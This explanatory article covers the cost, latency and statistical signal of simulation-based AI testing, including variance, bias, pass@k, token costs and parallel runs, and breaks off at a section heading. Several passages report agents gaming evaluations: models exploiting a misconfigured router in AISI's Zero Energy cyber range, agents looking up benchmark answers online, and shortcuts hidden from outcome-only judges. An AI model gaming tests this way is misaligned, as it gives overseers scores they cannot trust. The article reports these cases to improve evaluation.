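# Cost, latency and signal in simulation-based testing of AI systems

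## What simulation-based testing measures

Simulation-based testing means running an AI system in an artificial setting that imitates the real one and scoring what the system does there. For example, a customer-service agent might chat with a language model that plays the customer, or self-driving software might steer a simulated car down a simulated street. Developers test this way before a release and after each change, because testing an unfinished system on real customers or real roads is expensive and can hurt people. Independent evaluators also use simulations, often to find out what a new model can do.

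Testers often learn little for the money and time they spend on simulations. Running ten times as many simulations reduces random error only about threefold, and it does not correct errors caused by simulated customers behaving differently from real ones.

### The parts of a test

A simulated test has a system, a scenario, a simulator and a judge. The system is the thing the tester wants to know about. For a language-model agent that means more than the model, because some surrounding software gives the model its instructions and passes its commands on to tools. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the two together. A scenario is one specified situation, such as a customer with a given problem. The simulator is whatever stands in for the real world, and the judge is the program or model that scores what happened. One execution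 of the system on one scenario, from start to score, is a run, and a further run on the same scenario is a repeat. (Anthropic's words for scenario, run and judge are task, trial and grader.)

All four parts are easy to see in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark built around an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline. In one shop scenario, a language model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent under test sees none of this and has to find out what she wants by talking to her. It has a policy document to follow and a set of Python functions for reading and changing a mock database of 500 users,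 50 products and 1,000 orders.

The judge here is a few lines of code that return 1 if the database ended up in the single correct state and the two amounts of money appear in the agent's messages, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues concede that a 1 does not guarantee good service, since the agent may have issued the return without asking Davis to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy.

Evaluators disagree somewhat about how far a judge should look beyond the outcome. Anthropic advises scoring what the agent produced, not the path it took, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers didn't anticipate. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, summarising their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, want evaluators to examine the whole run, because an agent with tools can take shortcuts that the final state does not reveal. The two positions are closer than they sound,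 since Anthropic's staff also read the full records of many runs to check that the scores are fair. A team can base the score on the outcome and have people read the records to decide whether to trust that score.

### Four kinds of simulator

Mei Davis is a simulated user. Commercial tools now offer simulated users ready-made. In Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior*, each scenario consists of an opening message and a hidden plan that fixes the customer's goals and reactions. A turn limit, five by default, keeps conversations from continuing indefinitely.

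A simulated tool replaces software that the agent would operate in real use. *MCP-Persona* (2026) describes code copies of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark. To check that the copies behaved like the originals, the researchers took 50 records of real use, half of them failures, put each copy into the exact state that the real tool had been in, and compared the responses. Cruder copies, written from the documentation alone, returned generic error messages where the real server sends specific codes. This difference matters because an agent reads those messages to decide what to try next. The comparison tests fidelity, which is how closely a simulator reproduces the features of the real setting that affect the result.

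Simulation lets engineers test self-driving cars on events they might otherwise wait years to encounter. Waymo has driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real streets and billions in simulation (Waymo, 2026). Its newest simulator generates both camera images and lidar data, the laser measurements that give the car precise distances. Engineers can simulate a tornado, an elephant or a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. They can also replay a recorded drive to see what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding.

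Security evaluators test whether AI systems can break into computers on practice networks, called cyber ranges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds several. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and the score is the number of steps completed. AISI gave each model ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments) per run, counting both the text it read and the text it wrote.

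### Cost, latency and signal

Cost is the money, computing and staff time that a tester spends to obtain a result. Latency here is the time from the decision to test until somebody can use the result, though engineers also use the word for how quickly a system answers its users. Both vary widely. A simulated chat may cost cents and take minutes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest practice network, took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

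Signal is how much a result reduces uncertainty about the question the tester must answer. It is the hardest of the three to define because it depends on both the test and the question. For example, rerunning a set of scenarios that an agent already passes every time is a good way to catch new faults after a change, and Anthropic recommends keeping such sets for that purpose. The same set can't show whether the agent has improved, because its score is already at the maximum. At the other extreme, when a leading model fails a scenario in all of a hundred attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the scenario before the model.

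### An invented example: the refund agent

Quantifying signal takes some statistics, which are easier to follow with a worked example. The agent below handles refund requests for an online shop. The agent, the shop and all the figures are invented.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Success rate | about 70% of runs |
| Run with a simulated customer | $0.60; 8 minutes on average, 40 at the slowest |
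| Run with a trained person playing the customer | $12; counts as the truth |
| Variance of a single outcome | 0.21 |
| – part between scenarios | 0.12 |
| – part between repeats of one scenario | 0.09 |

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the agent's mean score is 0.7. Seven runs in ten are 0.3 above the mean and three in ten are 0.7 below it, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

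Differences between scenarios account for 0.12 of that spread, because some refund requests are simple and others are complicated, so their success rates differ. The remaining 0.09 comes from chance within a scenario. The customer and the agent word things differently from run to run, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. These two parts always add up to the total, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this fact to language-model tests.

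### From spread to error bars

The spread of the final estimate matters more to a tester than the spread of single runs. If a tester repeated the whole test many times, with fresh scenarios each time, the variance of the resulting success rates would be the variance of the estimate. For independent scenarios with one run each, this variance equals the single-run variance divided by the number of scenarios. The square root of the estimate's variance is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error due to chance alone.

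With 100 scenarios, the refund agent's estimate has a variance of 0.21 / 100 = 0.0021 and a standard error of about 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 70% gives an interval from 61% to 79%. If chance is the only source of error, about 95% of intervals built this way over repeated tests will contain the true value. The 100 runs cost $60.

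"The true value" can mean how the agent would do on refund requests in general, of which these 100 are a sample, or only how it does on these 100. The tester may want to know either. NIST's *New Report*, which presents the US standards agency's February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, calls these generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy. If only these 100 scenarios matter, the differences between scenarios are no longer a source of chance, because the tester will never draw another set, and only the 0.09 remains. With the same data, the standard error drops to 3 points and the interval narrows to between 64% and 76%. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. A shop about to serve new customers should use the wider interval.

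### Why a precise answer can be wrong

Bias is a systematic gap between what a test estimates and the truth. Variance shrinks as the runs pile up; bias stays where it is. To see how the two combine, write T for the truth and m for the average that the estimate would settle on over endless repetitions of the test. The error of any one estimate then splits in two:

estimate − T = (estimate − m) + (m − T)

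The first bracket is chance and the second is the bias. Square both sides and average over the repetitions. The cross term vanishes, because the chance part averages to zero, and what remains is

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose, for this calculation only, that simulated customers are more patient than real ones, so the refund agent succeeds in 70% of simulated runs but would succeed in only 65% of runs with people. The bias is 0.05 and its square is 0.0025. With 100 simulated runs, the mean squared error is 0.0021 + 0.0025 = 0.0046, which means a typical error of 6.8 points. With 10,000 runs, the variance is close to zero, but the typical error is still 5.0 points because the bias remains. The confidence interval, about 69% to 71%, looks precise but excludes the true rate of 65%. Those 10,000 runs cost $6,000, while 100 runs with trained people would have cost $1,200 and had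 a typical error of 4.8 points.

Any part of the test can introduce bias, and repeating the test does not remove it. Whether simulated customers resemble real ones is disputed, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls them unreliable proxies for people in its title. Judges can also mark correct answers wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the judge had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score was 95%.

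Zero Energy is a newer case. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. But according to Help Net Security, a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach its protected services without first taking over the outer computers. The results are therefore a biased measure of how these models would perform against a properly configured copy, and more runs would not remove the bias. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is much less affected, since the older model presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

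### Different questions need different tests

Zero Energy shows one way the signal depends on the question. An error that affects two systems equally cancels when a tester subtracts one score from the other. Testing both systems on the same scenarios can also cancel the differences between scenarios. Suppose the shop has a new version of its refund agent and runs both versions on 100 scenarios. If each version gets its own scenarios, the variances add up to (0.21 + 0.21) / 100, and the standard error of the difference is 6.5 points. If both run on the same 100 and each scenario is equally hard for both, only the variance from luck remains, (0.09 + 0.09) / 100, and the standard error is 4.2 points. Miller calls this pairing a "free" reduction in variance. Difficulty will match less closely between real versions, so the gain will be smaller, but pairing needs no extra runs.

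When simulation is used to estimate a success rate, the simulator's bias carries over into the estimate, with nothing to cancel it. The scenarios also have to resemble the requests customers send, in roughly the right proportions.

Simulating a representative sample of ordinary customers is nearly a waste of money if the goal is to find failures. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 ordinary runs has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100 of them. If a tester guesses what triggers the fault, perhaps a customer changing the order number halfway through, and writes scenarios in which it occurs in one run in ten, 22 runs give a 90% chance of seeing it. Waymo's engineers use the same approach when they simulate elephants. The success rate on such scenarios doesn't measure how well the system handles ordinary customers, and nobody should quote it as if it did. But a full record of one failed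 run may be enough for a developer to fix the fault.

Showing that a failure is rare is harder than finding one. Suppose the shop is worried that its agent will pay a refund to an impostor, and sees no such payment in n test runs. The usual standard error formula is unsuitable here because, with no failures in the data, it gives a variance of zero and an interval of zero width, which would imply that the failure never happens. The shop can instead find the highest failure rate p that could plausibly have produced n clean runs. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So 300 clean runs support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 clean runs, which cost $18,000 with simulated customers and $360,000 with people.

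Even then, the bound covers only the mix of customers in the test and the failures that the judge can detect. A test full of impostors bounds the failure rate among impostors, but the shop still has to find out how often impostors call. By the same arithmetic, a system that succeeds in all ten runs of a test may have a true success rate as low as 74%.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

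When testers repeat a scenario, they have to decide what counts as success over several attempts. Two measures with nearly identical names are common. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k repeats succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k succeed. Testers average both over the scenarios.

Pass@k suits tasks where one good attempt is enough and someone can identify it. A programmer can run ten drafts through automatic checks and keep the one that works, and an intruder needs to get in only once. Pass^k suits customer service, where k customers may bring the same problem and each expects the right answer. The two measures are equal at k = 1 and diverge as k increases. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding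 in all three.

That arithmetic assumes the same success rate on every scenario, which is rarely true. For the refund agent, let x be the success rate on a given scenario, with an average of 0.7 and a variance of 0.12. Pass^2 is the average of x², which equals the squared average plus the variance, or 0.7² + 0.12 = 61%. If all scenarios were equally hard, it would be 49%. Pass@2 is 1 − (0.3² + 0.12) = 79%, compared with 91% for equally hard scenarios. A request that is hard on the first attempt is still hard on the second, so repeated attempts at the same request agree more often than independent attempts with a 70% success rate would.

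The τ-bench results show how large this effect can be. GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark appeared in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts on the shop scenarios. It succeeded eight times in a row around 25% of the time, compared with the roughly 2% expected if all scenarios had been equally hard.

To estimate either measure, a tester runs each scenario at least k times and counts the successes. The share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes estimates pass^k, and the share that contain at least one success estimates pass@k. For example, eight runs with six successes form 28 possible pairs. Fifteen of those pairs contain two successes and 27 contain at least one, so the estimates for that scenario are 54% for pass^2 and 96% for pass@2. A developer could truthfully advertise either number, but a shop that has to answer every customer correctly needs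 the pass^2 figure.

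## What a test costs

The shop pays $0.60 for each simulated run of its refund agent. Suppose $0.40 of that pays for the tokens that the agent reads and writes, $0.12 for the simulated customer's tokens, $0.06 for the judge's and $0.02 for the computer that hosts the mock shop. The shop pays these costs on every run, but it paid only once to have the scenarios written. At half an hour each and $40 an hour, 100 scenarios cost $2,000 to write, about as much as running the whole set 33 times.

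The cost of n runs is F + c × n, where F is the one-time cost and c is the cost per run. Human review adds to F when people check the scenarios before use, and to c when they read the records of finished runs.

### Where the money goes

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. A 12-hour run with the model o1 cost about $400 in tokens per paper, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. A smaller model, o3-mini, then graded each attempt against a list of requirements for $66, or $1,320 for all 20. Grading with o1 would have cost $830 a paper, twice as much as running the agent, and been only slightly more accurate. It agreed with human graders on 84% of requirements, compared with 83% for o3-mini. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade each paper.

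Those prices are for outdated models, but the one-off work of writing the requirements has probably changed less. It took several weeks per paper, with help from each paper's original authors, and produced 8,316 requirements in total.

Other tests have the opposite balance. In *SecProbe* (2026), language models write the security scenarios for about $0.64 each, or $226 for 353 of them. Running each scenario once with nine models, in two kinds of surrounding software, takes a budget of about $5,000. (The $226 covers tokens only, and leaves out the time people spent building the generator.)

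Hardware usually makes up little of the cost of a test, except when the agent has to train its own models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a price survey connected with the EvalEval Coalition of evaluation researchers, gives an example from 2024. One pass over MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, took 1,800 GPU hours, which cost $2,700 out of a total of roughly $5,500.

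### Why long runs cost disproportionately more

A language model doesn't remember earlier calls, so the software around an agent normally sends the whole conversation again at every turn. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, writes the amount of text sent at turn t as

C_t = C_0 + Σ_{j<t} (o_j + r_j)

Here C_0 is the starting instructions, o_j is what the agent wrote at turn j, and r_j is what came back from the tool. If every turn adds the same number of tokens, a, then over T turns the agent reads

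T × C_0 + a × T(T − 1)/2

tokens, and the second term grows with the square of the length. Take 2,000 tokens of instructions and 500 new tokens a turn. A 20-turn run reads 135,000 tokens and a 40-turn run reads 470,000, which is 3.5 times as many for twice the length. A simulated customer played by a language model has the same problem, because it rereads the conversation too.

Providers reduce this cost by caching text they have already processed and charging less, typically a tenth of the normal price, when the model reads it again. With that discount, the 20-turn run costs as much as 24,000 full-price input tokens and the 40-turn run as much as 66,000, which is still 2.8 times as much. Kumar reconstructed the bills of 600 published coding runs and found that 98.6% of the input could come from a cache, so ignoring the discount would overstate the cost about sevenfold. The number of turns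 explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of the tools' responses explained only 4%.

The discount applies only if the beginning of the text stays the same from turn to turn. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured cache reuse of 1% or lower in applications that rearrange their text at each turn. Cache use can also depend on the route a request takes. *ExploitBench* (2026), a security benchmark, got about 99% of its input from the cache when it contacted the model providers directly and none when it used an intermediary service. The direct route halved the bill without changing the scores. A published price is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how much of the input came from a cache.

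### Paying more for the same score

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton, is the best public record of what it costs to test agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each, but costs varied widely by benchmark. One pass over ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one pass over Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on websites, cost over $450. The researchers estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, and left that test out.

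Expensive setups often did no better than cheap ones. The examples below come from Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* page. Each price is for one pass over the benchmark, and the name in brackets is the software around the model.

| Benchmark | Cheaper setup | More expensive setup |
|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5 Medium (SeeAct): 42.3%, $171 | Claude Sonnet 4 (Browser-Use): 40.0%, $1,577 |
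| τ-bench, airline | o4-mini High (Tool Calling): 56.0%, $11 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Generalist): 54.0%, $180 |
| SciCode | o4-mini Low (Zero Shot): 9.2%, $1.74 | o3 Medium (Tool Calling): 9.2%, $111 |
| GAIA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Generalist): 74.5%, $178 | Claude Opus 4.1 High (Generalist): 68.5%, $562 |

On eight of the nine benchmarks, another setup scored higher than the most expensive model and cost less. Kapoor and colleagues also compared the same models at lower and higher reasoning effort, and the extra reasoning did not raise the score in 21 of 36 comparisons.

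With 300 tasks, each Online Mind2Web score has a standard error of almost 3 points, so SeeAct's lead of about 2 points could easily be luck. The ninefold difference in price is a much more reliable finding. Most of these pairs differ in both the model and the software, so they don't show which one accounts for the extra cost. Still, on six of the nine benchmarks, setups that used more tokens tended to score higher.

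A tester evaluating a particular model can't swap it for a cheaper one, but can often choose the software around it. In *ExploitBench*, GPT-5.5 cost $51 a run in the benchmark's own plain software and $10 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where it also got further.

The price per run doesn't include all of the project's work and spending. Before the team built shared setup software, one person could spend a week setting up a single benchmark. Changes by model providers also kept breaking the agents. The team paid for a full set of τ-bench runs, then had to discard the results after discovering that one agent's instructions contained examples from the benchmark.

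### Prices in 2026

The OpenHands Index is a public leaderboard that records the cost of running recent models on five benchmarks, all with the same agent program, OpenHands. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected these costs in June 2026 and identifies the first model only as "Claude 5".

| Model | Commit0 (54 tasks) | GAIA (165) | SWT-bench (500) | SWE-bench Verified (500) | SWE-bench Multimodal (517) | All five |
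|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 | $674 | $1,305 | $735 | $715 | $2,270 | $5,699 |
| GPT-5.5 | $300 | $122 | $460 | $760 | $1,453 | $3,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $64 | $297 | $810 | $935 | $641 | $2,747 |

No model is the cheapest on every benchmark. Claude 5 costs slightly less than the others on SWE-bench Verified but almost eleven times as much as GPT-5.5 on GAIA, so a price per token, or a price from a different benchmark, is a poor predictor of what a test will cost. These prices are for one pass, and Shi and colleagues point out that a team tuning an agent may make dozens of passes in one development cycle.

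Costs vary more in security tests. *ExploitBench* gives an agent a known, already fixed flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Each model gets three runs on each of 41 flaws, or 123 runs in total. The average run cost $0.77 with MiniMax M2.7 and $204 with Claude Mythos Preview, or about $95 and $25,000 for the full set. In this case the more expensive model was much better. Mythos Preview completed the attack on 18 of the 41 flaws, and none of the other eight models completed any under the same conditions.

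*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) ran part of the same benchmark on cheaper models, at an average of $2.82 a run with DeepSeek and $14.56 with MiMo. Because MiMo cost more, the paper compared fewer methods on it and based one MiMo result on a single set of runs.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a robotics method, FAEA, that averaged 7.4 attempts and $4.08 per task on LIBERO Goal, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

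### Have falling token prices lowered the bill?

Test costs have fallen, but by less than token prices, and not reliably for the newest models. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4.1, and a third of that for its successor, Opus 4.5. The leaderboard's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives $169 for a pass over CORE-Bench Hard, compared with $412 for the older model in the same software. If both models had read and written the same number of tokens, the bill would have dropped to $137, so the newer model apparently used more.

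Sometimes the extra tokens outweigh the price cut. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached text by 75%. In November, by contrast, the firm found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cost about 17% less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon and scored slightly higher.

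The savings are much larger for anyone who doesn't need the strongest model. The programmer Simon Willison pointed to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost about $0.028 per task on Artificial Analysis's index. Several models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much, and those that scored higher cost between $0.40 and $3. Cheap models like this can lower the cost of a simulated customer or a judge if they are good enough for the job. They don't lower the token cost of the system under test when that system is the newest and most expensive model.

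In 2022, testing one model on HELM, a large set of mostly single-answer questions, cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees. The OpenHands totals of $2,747 to $5,699 fall within that range. Tokens have become far cheaper since then, but testers now use them on agents that work for dozens of turns.

### Variance times cost

A cheap run is a bargain only if it tells the tester enough. The standard way to compare designs is to multiply the variance of a single run, v, by its cost, c. A budget B buys B/c independent runs, so

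variance of the estimate = v / (B/c) = v × c / B

For any given budget, the design with the smaller v × c gives the more precise estimate. Peter Glynn and Ward Whitt's *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators* (1992) shows that when runs differ in cost, as conversations do, the rule still holds for large budgets, with c as the average cost.

A run that costs twice as much can be the better buy. Suppose the shop wants to know how often its refund agent explains a decision clearly, which no simple program can check, and the true rate is 70%. With a cheap language model as judge, a run costs $0.60, but the judge is wrong 20% of the time, on good and bad explanations alike. With a careful judge that makes almost no mistakes, a run costs $1.20.

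The cheap judge will pass 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the runs. If the shop knows the judge's error rate, it can remove this bias by subtracting 0.2 from the pass rate and dividing by 0.6, which gives 70% again. But dividing by 0.6 also magnifies the random error, raising the variance of one verdict from 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236 to 0.236 / 0.6² = 0.654.

| | Cheap judge | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|
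| Cost per run, c | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Variance per run, v | 0.654 | 0.21 |
| v × c | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Runs for $120 | 200 | 100 |
| Standard error for $120 | 5.7 points | 4.6 points |

The shop would need 312 runs with the cheap judge, at a cost of $187, to match the careful judge's 4.6 points. If the cheap judge were wrong only 10% of the time, though, its v × c would be 0.21 and it would be the better buy.

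Variance times cost (v × c) leaves out one-off costs. If building the careful judge costs $2,000 in staff time and saves $67 per test, it pays for itself after about 30 tests. The measure also doesn't account for bias. On the refund agent's success rate, simulated customers have a v × c of 0.126, against 2.52 for trained people, which makes them 20 times as efficient by this measure. Yet when the simulated customers were too patient, a small test with people was more accurate than a large simulated one. The measure is a fair comparison only between designs whose estimates would converge on the same answer, or nearly the same one.

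### Who can afford to test

Some researchers worry that these prices will leave AI testing to the companies that build the systems. Chen and colleagues expect independent evaluators' ability to take part to depend increasingly on funding. Hugging Face calculates that comparing six models on *PaperBench*, with three repeats each, would cost more than $150,000, while a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model would barely notice the price of an evaluation. Outside evaluators can ask developers for help, but that makes them less independent. The Princeton team, for example, received free credits from OpenAI and Google to test those companies' models.

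Cost is less of a barrier for some tests than others. A full set of ExploitBench runs cost about $95 with the cheapest model, and a pass over ScienceAgentBench costs less than many textbooks. Prices are highest for the strongest models and the longest tasks, where outside checks matter most.

Evaluators can waste money by repeating runs that others have paid for. According to Hugging Face, a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, because the earlier ones published only a final score. If they published every run, with its settings and full record, the next team could spend its budget on something new. Kumar's study shows that this can work, because its findings about cost came from runs that others had paid for and released.

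*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared archive built for this purpose. It holds more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The paper conservatively estimates that reproducing these results would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, before counting the extra expense of agents and repeats. It does not estimate how much anyone has saved so far by using the archive.

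Old results are often hard to reuse because important details are missing. In 98% of the archive's entries, nobody recorded which service or software ran the model. Such details can change the score a great deal. The model LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark because the testers used different evaluation software. Batzner and colleagues store individual runs where they can get them, but contributors don't have to provide them.

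Publishing complete runs can also spoil a benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent looked up the answers online, and the Princeton team now encrypts its records before release to keep them out of automatically collected training data. Sharing can't help with the first test of a system, because no archive has its runs yet. Somebody has to pay in full for the first runs of a new model, or of a new version of a shop's private refund agent.

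## How long a result takes

Suppose the shop decides at nine in the morning to run its refund agent 1,000 times, ten times on each of its 100 scenarios. The conversations are only one part of the wait for an answer. These times are invented, like the rest of the example:

| Part of the wait | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Staff choose the settings and try a few runs | 60 |
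| Queueing | The test waits for free machines | 30 |
| Running | The agent talks to 1,000 simulated customers | up to 200 |
| Scoring | The judge marks the conversations | 10 |
| Reading | Two people share 100 records, at five minutes each | 250 |

The total is just over nine hours. Some parts can overlap, since the judge can mark each conversation as it ends and the readers can start before the last conversation finishes. Preparation is short only because the scenarios already exist. Writing them took 50 hours.

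### Running many tests at once

At 8 minutes each, 1,000 runs take 8,000 minutes, or about five and a half days, if they happen one after another. The shop can shorten this by running conversations in parallel. With 50 slots, each handling one run at a time, the runs take at least 8,000 / 50 = 160 minutes.

It will probably take somewhat longer, because the slots won't all finish together. In the worst case, one of the slow 40-minute conversations starts last and 49 slots sit idle while it finishes. But no slot is idle while runs are still waiting, so the last run must start by minute 160 and end by minute 200. In general, if W is the total running time, s the number of slots and L the length of the slowest run, then

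running time is at least the larger of W/s and L, and at most W/s + L

| Slots | W/s | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 160 minutes | 160 to 200 minutes |
| 500 | 16 minutes | 40 to 56 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 minutes | 40 minutes |

Going from 50 slots to 500 completes the runs only about four times as fast, because the slowest conversation still takes 40 minutes. It cuts the total wait by about a quarter, from 550 minutes to 406, because people still need four hours to read the records. With 1,000 slots every run starts at once, so adding more would save no time.

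With 50 slots, the shop can save up to 40 minutes without buying anything if earlier tests show which scenarios produce long conversations. It can start those first and fill the gaps at the end with short ones.

A team that reports a result before the slowest conversations finish shouldn't simply leave them out. Suppose 5% of conversations take much longer than the rest, and the agent succeeds in only 30% of them. If the overall success rate is 70%, the agent must succeed in about 72% of the other conversations, so leaving out the slow ones would overstate the rate by about 2 points.

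Adding slots need not raise token costs, because providers charge by the token and the same 1,000 conversations use the same number of tokens. Hosting can cost more if the shop pays for idle machines. In the worst case, it pays for 500 slots for 56 minutes, or 28,000 slot-minutes, compared with 10,000 for 50 slots. At the example's prices, the difference adds about $45 to a $600 test, and the shop can avoid most of that by switching machines off as they run out of work.

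Large agent tests already run in parallel on many machines. Kapoor's team at Princeton cut its testing time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of them. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports tests of agents on simulated Android apps, with 7,740 runs per model. The paper estimates that this takes a few hours when the runs are spread across enough containers, which are isolated copies of the software. Finishing in three hours would mean completing about 43 runs a minute.

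The Meta team also did some of the work before the runs. Its apps have more than 3.2 million possible starting configurations. Some would make a task impossible, for example because the account balance is too small for the requested transfer, and others would leave the agent nothing to do. A program removes both kinds before any agent starts, so nobody has to find them later by reading failed runs. Each run still needs some set-up, because the software has to load the right data before the agent begins. If this added one minute to each refund conversation, 1,000 runs on 50 slots would take 20 minutes longer.

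### Steps that have to happen in order

Running conversations in parallel helps because they don't depend on each other. Within a conversation, though, the agent can't answer a message that the customer hasn't written yet. If a typical refund conversation needs 20 language model calls, one after another, at an average of 24 seconds each, it lasts 8 minutes, and extra parallel slots can't shorten that.

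Faster answers can shorten a test. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs Claude Opus 5.5 at up to 2.5 times the usual writing speed for twice the standard price, and the company says the model is otherwise unchanged. It doesn't shorten the delay before the model's first word or the time a tool takes to respond. If the agent spends 25 minutes of a 40-minute conversation writing and 15 minutes waiting, Fast mode at full speed would cut the writing to 10 minutes and the whole conversation to 25. With 500 slots, the shop could pay the higher price only for the scenarios it expects to be slow, since the test can't end until those finish.

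### Tasks tied to a real clock

Some tasks include work that takes hours however fast the model is. MLE-bench allows 24 hours for each of its 75 data-science competitions because the agent has to train its own models. Running all 75 would take 75 days on one graphics processor and one day on 75 processors. Adding more processors would not shorten it further.

RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven research tasks. Its developer, the evaluation group METR, limited both agents and human experts to 8 hours per attempt so that it could compare them. One attempt at each task takes up to 56 hours in total if run in sequence, or up to 8 in parallel. ResearchGym, a newer benchmark of this kind, gives agents 12 to 24 hours for each of five research tasks, according to Hugging Face. Running each task three times makes 15 attempts, which can take a day even in parallel.

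A time limit also makes the score depend on how quickly the provider answers. If slow replies use up one of an agent's eight hours in RE-Bench, the agent has seven left for research, and its score may fall even though the model is the same. A tester comparing two models on such a test should check that both responded at normal speed.

Simulated time can pass faster than real time. If a refund depends on a parcel that takes three days to come back, a mock shop can instantly set its clock forward three days. But the system under test still needs time to compute. For example, a simulator might take 3 seconds to calculate the physics of a robot-arm task that would last 60 seconds in reality. If the robot's software makes 10 decisions per simulated second and needs 0.05 seconds for each, its 600 decisions take 30 seconds. The run then takes 33 seconds, and a faster simulator could shorten it by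 at most 3 seconds.

Many simulators pause the simulated world while the software computes. This can hide a fault, because a real car keeps moving while its software decides whether to brake. Testers who care about reaction time have to keep the simulated clock running while the software computes.

### Waiting for capacity

Providers limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute, so a tester with plenty of slots may still have to wait. Suppose each refund run uses 150,000 tokens in total and the shop's account allows 2 million a minute. The whole test uses 150 million tokens, so it takes at least 75 minutes however many slots the shop has. About 107 simultaneous conversations use the full allowance, so adding more slots would not shorten the test.

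UK AISI publishes a free testing program called Inspect, along with its documentation. *Parallelism* explains that Inspect runs many tests at once but caps the number of connections to the model. If a test hits the provider's limit anyway, it may stop halfway. *Eval Sets* recommends keeping a separate log folder for each set of tests, so the tester can restart hours later without repeating the finished work.

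Shared machines create another queue. Suppose several teams use the same 50 slots, one test at a time, and each test takes 160 minutes. If requests arrive at random and u is the share of time that the slots are busy, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

average wait = 160 × u / (2 × (1 − u)) minutes

The 30-minute queue in the table corresponds to slots that are busy 27% of the time. At 50% the average wait is 80 minutes, and at 90% it is 12 hours. Spare capacity keeps the queue short, so removing machines because they are idle half the time would lengthen the wait.

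People are often the scarcest resource. The shop could halve its reading time by assigning four readers instead of two, but the new readers would have to learn what counts as a good answer, and the team would have to check that the readers agree.

### Half price for a slower answer

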